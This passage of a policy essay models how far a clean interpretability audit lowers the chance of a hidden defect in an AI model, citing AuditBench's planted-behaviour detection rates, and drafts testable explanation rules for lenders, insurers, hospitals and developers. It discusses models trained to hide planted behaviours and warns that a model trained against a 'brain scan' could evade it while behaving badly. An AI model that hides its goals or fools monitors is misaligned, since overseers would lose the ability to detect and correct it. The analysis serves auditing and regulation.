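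chance of a defect after a clean scan = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

An alarm would be stronger evidence than a clean scan. It would raise the chance of a defect from 10% to 62.5%, because 750 of the 1,200 alarms are correct. Researchers can also follow up an alarm, as they did when they looked for the faulty translations, but a clean scan gives them nothing more to check.

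The result depends on the starting probability, which is a judgment people can disagree about. Someone who started at 1% would end at about 0.3%, while someone who started at 30% would end at about 10%.

A detection rate of 75% would also be hard to justify from the existing experiments. Three of the four teams in Anthropic's game succeeded, but they all examined the same model and did not have the same access. Even if they had been four fair trials, the 95% interval would run from about 30% to 95%. The AuditBench rates come from many more runs, and they are lower. With the other two numbers unchanged, they would give these results:

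| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance of a defect after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Illustration | 2.8% |
| 58.0% | AuditBench, best set of tools | 4.7% |
| 35.5% | AuditBench, chat alone | 7.0% |
| 22.2% | AuditBench, average on the hardest models | 8.3% |
| 5% | Equal to the false alarm rate | 10% |

In the last row, the scan provides no evidence of a defect, because it raises an alarm equally often whether or not there is one. AuditBench can't supply the false alarm rate, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. To measure it, a provider would have to run the same procedure on models believed to be sound and count the alarms. The provider also needs a rule for when a guess counts as an alarm, because an investigator that always submits ten guesses would raise an alarm on every model if every guess counted.

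### Planted defects and natural ones

These detection rates are for defects that researchers planted, and real defects might be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal activity. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar pattern in the weights, where the changes behind a planted behaviour are "geometrically concentrated". A defect that developed gradually throughout training might be more widely spread. Some planted defects are also conspicuous. In January 2026 Anthropic announced on its *Alignment Science Blog* that its audits could catch an overt saboteur, but this is little evidence that they could catch a subtle one.

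Natural defects could be easier to find in one respect. AuditBench trained its models not to confess, while a developer's ordinary mistake, such as the untranslated answers, involves no attempt to hide anything. This difference matters most for the defects that worry people most, such as a model that learns to hide its goals because doing so earns it better scores. Nobody has a large collection of natural examples for measuring detection.

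An assessor can allow for defects unlike the planted ones by splitting the possible defects into two groups. Suppose half resemble the planted ones and the scan detects 75% of them, but it detects only 15% of the other half. Of 1,000 models with a defect, the scan would miss 125 whose defects resemble the planted ones and 425 whose defects do not, so more than three-quarters of the missed defects would be of the unfamiliar kind. The overall detection rate would fall to 45%, and a clean scan would lower the chance of a defect from 10% to only about 6%.

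A second tool helps only if it misses different defects from the first. If it also had a 75% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first tool's, two clean scans would reduce the chance of a defect from 10% to about 0.8%. If both tools relied on the same layer, or if researchers had tuned both on the same planted defects, they would probably miss many of the same cases, and the chance of a defect after two clean scans could be close to the chance after one.

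## Writing the requirement and what applies when it cannot be met

A usable interpretability requirement states what claim must be established, who the explanation is for, what evidence is needed, how much error is acceptable, who checks it and with what access, and what happens if the requirement is not met. The consequences of failure are hardest to write when the requirement is not met because nobody can explain the model. Financial and insurance regulators have given this case the most thought, and their answers range from banning such models to allowing them with extra safeguards.

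### A vague clause and a testable one

Suppose a regulator wants lenders to tell refused applicants the true reasons for a low score. A first draft might read:

> Lenders must ensure that AI systems are sufficiently transparent and must, where feasible, give applicants a meaningful explanation of the outcome.

An examiner could hardly ever show that a lender had broken this rule, because the lender decides what is sufficient, feasible and meaningful. A testable version is longer:

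> A lender that refuses a personal loan because of a model's score must send the applicant a letter naming the two factors that lowered the score most. A factor's effect is the average rise in the score when the applicant's value for that factor is replaced with those of 100 approved applicants, whom the regulator selects each year. Every year, an examiner who can run the model repeats this calculation for every factor in 1,050 refusals chosen at random. A letter is wrong if it leaves out a factor whose effect was more than five points greater than that of a factor it names. If more than five of the 1,050 letters are wrong, the lender must recheck all its letters from that year, correct the wrong ones, and stop using the model to refuse loans until a new sample passes.

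The five-point margin prevents arguments over near ties. The regulator picks the comparison group so that the lender can't choose a convenient one. In the United States the clause would have to allow more than two factors, since Regulation B does not let a lender leave out a principal reason.

The sample size protects accurate lenders as well as applicants. An examiner who finds no more than five wrong letters among 1,050 can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the letters are wrong. A sample of 300 with no errors would support the same conclusion, but a lender that gets one letter in 500 wrong would fail that test about 45% of the time and the larger test about 2% of the time. If a lender sends fewer than 1,050 refusals a year, the examiner can check them all and apply the 1% limit directly.

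### Drafting in order

1. Write the claim so that a test could show it to be false. "The system is transparent" does not qualify, while "the letter names the two factors that lowered the score most" does.

2. Name the audience, and write a separate claim for each one. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) distinguishes three in its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025). As Burning Cost (2026), a blog for insurance pricing teams, summarises them, supervisors and auditors get an explanation of the whole model, customers get a plain account of a material decision if they ask, and intermediaries learn when AI drives a decision that affects their own duties.

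3. Specify the evidence and the records someone would need to reproduce it. EIOPA's documentation template for higher-risk systems includes the exact versions of software libraries and, for high-impact uses, the seeds that started any random process. Without these, a checker who reruns the same code may get a different answer and be unable to tell why.

4. Set the acceptable error before anyone runs the test. Burning Cost makes the same point about monitoring: an insurer that tracks a measure of accuracy also has to say what level would make it retrain the model.

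5. Name the checker and the access. A company that buys its model cannot give an examiner more access than its supplier allows, so Burning Cost advises insurers to secure audit access and the right to outside testing in the contract.

6. State what follows from failure, and treat a failed test separately from one that nobody can carry out. A lender whose letters are wrong can correct them. A lender whose model has no reasons that anyone can check needs a different rule.

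### Rules for models nobody can explain

The strictest rule is in the United Arab Emirates, where, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the central bank's 2022 standards do not allow a firm to treat a third-party model as fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. The rule is easy to apply, but if read literally, it would exclude every large language model that a bank licenses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 UK survey in which half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models. Japan's financial regulator accepts that checks on such models may have to rely on the best information available.

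South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. It covers "high-impact" AI in listed areas such as health care and loan assessment. Article 34 obliges companies to have a plan for explaining the system's final results, the main criteria behind those results, and the training data in outline. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) quotes a translation in which "to the extent technically feasible" limits only the explanation of the final results, while Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* applies the limit to all three. A company whose model yields no usable reasons must still explain its main criteria under the first translation, but might have to explain very little under the second.

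Either way, the Act lets the company use the model. The company must manage risks and assign people to oversee the system, but these duties apply to every high-impact system, and the Act adds none when an explanation is missing. A company can therefore reduce what it has to explain by choosing a more opaque model. A drafter can close this gap by asking whether an explanation is feasible for the task rather than for the model the company chose. Under that test, an explanation is feasible if a readable scorecard could do the task about as well.

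The Korean duty also protects fewer people than it appears to. Park explains that the ministry's guidelines treat an employer using hiring software as the "user" whom the Act protects, while the Act gives the job applicant almost no protection. The guidelines also limit the hiring category to fully automated systems. Breaches can lead to orders to correct or suspend a service and to fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. However, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, though Park describes exceptions for serious cases such as loss of life. Lee (2025) reported in *S. Korea* that when the government published a draft of the detailed rules in 2025, critics called the result "effectively unregulated" and others called it harmful to competitiveness.

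When an insurer cannot fully explain an AI system, EIOPA expects it to compensate with guardrails and human oversight, according to GRC Report's *EIOPA Lays Out AI Governance Expectations for Insurance Sector*. The draft opinion had also suggested avoiding black boxes or confining complex AI to limited purposes, according to Arthur Cox's *EIOPA Consults On Draft Opinion On AI Governance And Risk Management* (2025). The opinion is addressed to national supervisors and interprets existing insurance law. It does not cover uses that are high-risk under the AI Act, such as pricing life and health insurance. Insurers remain responsible for systems they buy, and the Actuarial Association of Europe, or AAE (2025), agrees.

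Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, propose the most detailed conditions. A supervisor could waive its explainability standard for a complex model that performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall in explainability would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use is. The bank would have to accept frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results, closer monitoring, stronger human oversight and a "circuit breaker" that automatically halts the model in extreme conditions. For uses that could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank would also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

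They suggest tighter limits on models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, because a bank gains when such a model underestimates risk. A supervisor could allow complex models only for certain types of exposure, or set an output floor. For example, if the standard method values a bank's risks at €1 billion, a floor of 85% means that the bank must count at least €850 million, even if its own model calculates €600 million.

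General rules in Singapore and Israel cover this case in less detail. Singapore's FEAT principles for financial firms, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe them, call for ways for people to ask about an AI-driven decision, appeal it and have it reviewed. An appeal can work even if nobody can explain the model, provided the reviewer can make the decision afresh. According to Park, Israel's policy is to regulate AI sector by sector with soft tools. Its financial regulators can therefore set a different level of explanation, and a different fallback, for each use.

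| Source | Status | If no adequate explanation exists |
|---|---|---|
| UAE central bank | Standards for financial firms | Forbids third-party models the firm does not fully understand |
| South Korea | Law | Allows the use; the duty to explain shrinks |
| EIOPA | Opinion to supervisors | Accepts guardrails and human oversight |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Proposal | Waiver with safeguards; limits or a floor for capital models |
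| Singapore's FEAT principles | Principles | Offer appeal and review |
| Israel | National policy | Leaves the answer to each sector's regulator |

### Choosing a compensating control

Nearly all of these schemes include human oversight, but it is often a poor substitute for an explanation. A loan officer who sees only a score of 430 has no basis for deciding whether it is wrong. Oversight works better if the officer judges the application without seeing the score, because the two judgments are then independent and a large difference between them is a reason to review the case again. This takes more staff time, which may be why few rules specify it.

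The control should also serve the same purpose as the explanation it replaces. If the purpose was to let applicants contest a decision, a person whom the model wrongly refused needs a fresh decision from someone who does not rely on the model. Closer monitoring of the model's average accuracy would not help that person. If the purpose was to rule out a rare catastrophe, the control has to limit what the model can do, because an appeal would come too late.

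An output floor works even if nobody understands the model. It limits errors in the dangerous direction without restricting the model in the other. Other fields can use the same idea. For example, an insurer could let an opaque model refer claims to an investigator but never reject them, so that its mistakes would cause delays rather than refusals.

Guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, offers several options that a drafter could put in order. An insurer would first consider a simpler model if the risks are high or the explanation tools are weak. It would make sure that a system it cannot trust in unfamiliar conditions fails safely or hands over to a person. It would turn to guardrails and oversight, and document them, only if it still could not reach the desired level of explanation. The simpler model should come first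 because a company that can go straight to guardrails and oversight has little reason to look for one. A waiver should also expire, so that the company has to make its case again as methods improve.

### Costs and incentives

Testing costs less than the size of the sample suggests. If the lender's model has 20 factors, the examiner runs it 2,000 times for each letter, or 2.1 million times for the whole sample. At one cent per run, that is $21,000 a year. Staff time probably costs more for both the lender and the regulator, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that supervisors will need training to understand what firms send them. The best way to contain the cost is to demand less where less is at stake. In its response to the draft opinion, AAE argued that long-established statistical pricing models, which actuaries can fully explain, should not carry the same obligations as opaque systems.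 According to Burning Cost, the final opinion probably exempts them. Such an exemption also rewards insurers for choosing models that people can understand.

A company can measure how much accuracy it loses by using a simpler model. Suppose a lender tests an opaque model and a scorecard on the same 10,000 past loans. In 500 cases only the opaque model correctly predicts whether the borrower repaid, and in 300 only the scorecard does. The opaque model's advantage is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 2.6. It is clearly more accurate on these loans, but the regulator still has to decide how large an advantage justifies a waiver, preferably before seeing the result. The test also can't show how well either model predicts repayment by applicants the lender rejected, because past loans include only people it approved. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would have developers show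 the improvement in a variety of scenarios with substantially different inputs. They also cite the view of Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models may not always predict better.

A mandate can also produce explanations that exist only to satisfy it. The think tank ITIF, in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), worries about undue burdens, and the Korean edition argues that process-centred duties in the Act, including the designation of high-impact AI, add paperwork more than accountability. Under the September 2025 draft rules, as described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, companies would publish the main contents of their explanation plan on a website and keep compliance documents for five years. A company could do both while giving people false reasons. Under the testable lending clause,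 which requires no plan, the examiner checks the letters, and a lender fails if they are wrong, even if its paperwork is excellent.

A harder problem arises when developers train a model until it passes a required test. If training uses the results of Amodei's proposed "brain scan," for example, the model may learn to produce internal activity that the scan doesn't flag while still behaving badly. A regulator can reduce this risk by having an independent evaluator keep one method and one set of test cases secret from the developer, and by requiring the developer to disclose which tools influenced training. These measures don't eliminate the risk, because developers can guess what a secret test looks for and learn more each time a model fails it.

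Fixed costs favour large firms. A $21,000 test adds about 2 cents per letter for a lender that refuses a million people a year, but $4.20 for one that refuses 5,000. ITIF warns that the Korean rules could distort competition. Large companies can also avoid some access problems by building their own models. EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) found that European insurers mostly develop their AI systems themselves, but a small lender may have to buy one. The solution is for small lenders to share the test. If fifty of them use the same model and the same letter-writing software, the examiner can draw one sample from all of them, at a cost of $420 each. Excusing small lenders would be cheaper still, but their applicants would lose the protection.

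### Requirements for one model in three jobs

In the earlier example of three organisations that license the same language model, the first uses it only to draft emails, so the main risk is that someone will start using it for something else.

> The employer must tell staff in writing that the tool is for drafting and that they may not use it to assess people. Every quarter, someone outside the team reads 300 randomly chosen sessions. If any session helped decide what a person would receive, the employer must stop that use until it has graded the stakes and met the requirement for that grade.

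If the reader finds no such session, the employer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of sessions are of this kind, without anyone needing to know how the model writes an email.

The lender has to meet the testable clause, with an addition for language models.

> The model may score an application only from a form with fixed fields. Until the lender's letters pass the test, the model may copy figures from documents into the form, but the lender must use a points scorecard to make the decision.

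The fixed fields give the examiner a complete list of factors to rank. If the application is free text, the model's score might depend on spelling, tone or a mention of a neighbourhood. An examiner can test each factor they think of, but no current method can show that they have thought of them all.

A language model's score may also vary between runs on the same form. If the standard deviation is 10 points, averaging 100 runs for each factor lets the examiner compare two factors to within about 3 points, which is inside the clause's five-point margin. If the standard deviation were three times as large, the examiner would need nine times as many runs for the same precision.

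For the hospital, performance matters more than reasons, and the staff are part of what it has to test.

> Before staff see any rankings, the hospital must run the model alongside normal triage. This test must include at least 3,000 patients who turn out to need immediate treatment, and the model must not place any of them in the lower half of the queue. In a separate trial on past cases, nurses must then catch at least 90% of errors planted in the rankings. If the model fails the first test, the hospital may not use it. If the nurses fail the second, they must set each patient's urgency before they see the ranking, and the model may raise that urgency but never lower it.

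Finding no failures among 3,000 patients rules out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. A hospital that sees five such patients a day would need 600 days to reach that number, but ten similar hospitals could reach it together in 60. Many hospitals would probably fail the second test. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, physicians who received wrong advice were right only about a quarter of the time. The restricted version would then be the normal way to use the model. Even then, moving one patient up the queue makes others wait longer, so the hospital should also track waiting times.

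The fourth requirement applies to the developer, whatever the customers do with the model.

> For each behaviour that could cause a catastrophe, the developer must state the highest tolerable failure rate and how many realistic trials it has run. If it has run fewer trials than three divided by that rate, an independent evaluator with access to the model's weights and internal activity must search for the behaviour. The evaluator must publish how often its methods detect defects planted by others, and how often they raise false alarms. Until the evidence is sufficient, the developer must restrict the model, including inside the company, as if the behaviour were present.

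The evaluator can meet this requirement today because it requires a search with known error rates, not proof that the model is safe. It sets no pass mark for the search. The best tools in AuditBench found 58% of planted behaviours, so a search that finds nothing would leave too much doubt to justify lifting the restrictions, which might include human approval for irreversible actions and a ban on unsupervised access to critical systems. The restrictions are easier to test than the model's intentions, since the evaluator can assume the worst about the model and try to get round them.

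In the table below, † marks an entry that no current method can fully verify.

| | Drafting emails | Scoring loans | Ranking emergency patients | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Low, unless the use changes | High for the applicant, often reversible | Very high, often irreversible | Potentially catastrophic |
| Purpose | Notice a change of use | Let applicants contest a refusal | Let nurses supervise the ranking | Rule out rare catastrophic behaviour |
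| Depth | Documentation | Decision reasons (complete reasons from free text †) | Behavioural evidence (reasons for a single ranking †) | Behavioural evidence, and internal evidence that a behaviour is absent † |
| Test | 300 sessions each quarter | 1,050 letters a year, with every factor replaced | 3,000 urgent patients, then planted errors | Realistic trials, then a search with published error rates |
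| Checker | Someone outside the team | Examiner who can run the model | Hospitals together, with an independent statistician | Independent evaluator with access to weights and internal activity |
| Fallback | Stop the new use and grade it | A scorecard decides | Nurses judge first; the model may only raise urgency | Restrict the model as if the behaviour were present |

The marked entries need a review date, and EIOPA's plan to look again at supervisory practice two years after its opinion is a reasonable precedent. The drafter can also state in advance what result would make the search of the underlying model a test that the model must pass. For example, the search could become a test once a method detects 95% of defects that its builders have never seen and wrongly flags 1% of sound models. If real defects were as easy to find as those, a clean scan would reduce the chance of a defect from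 10% to about 0.6%.
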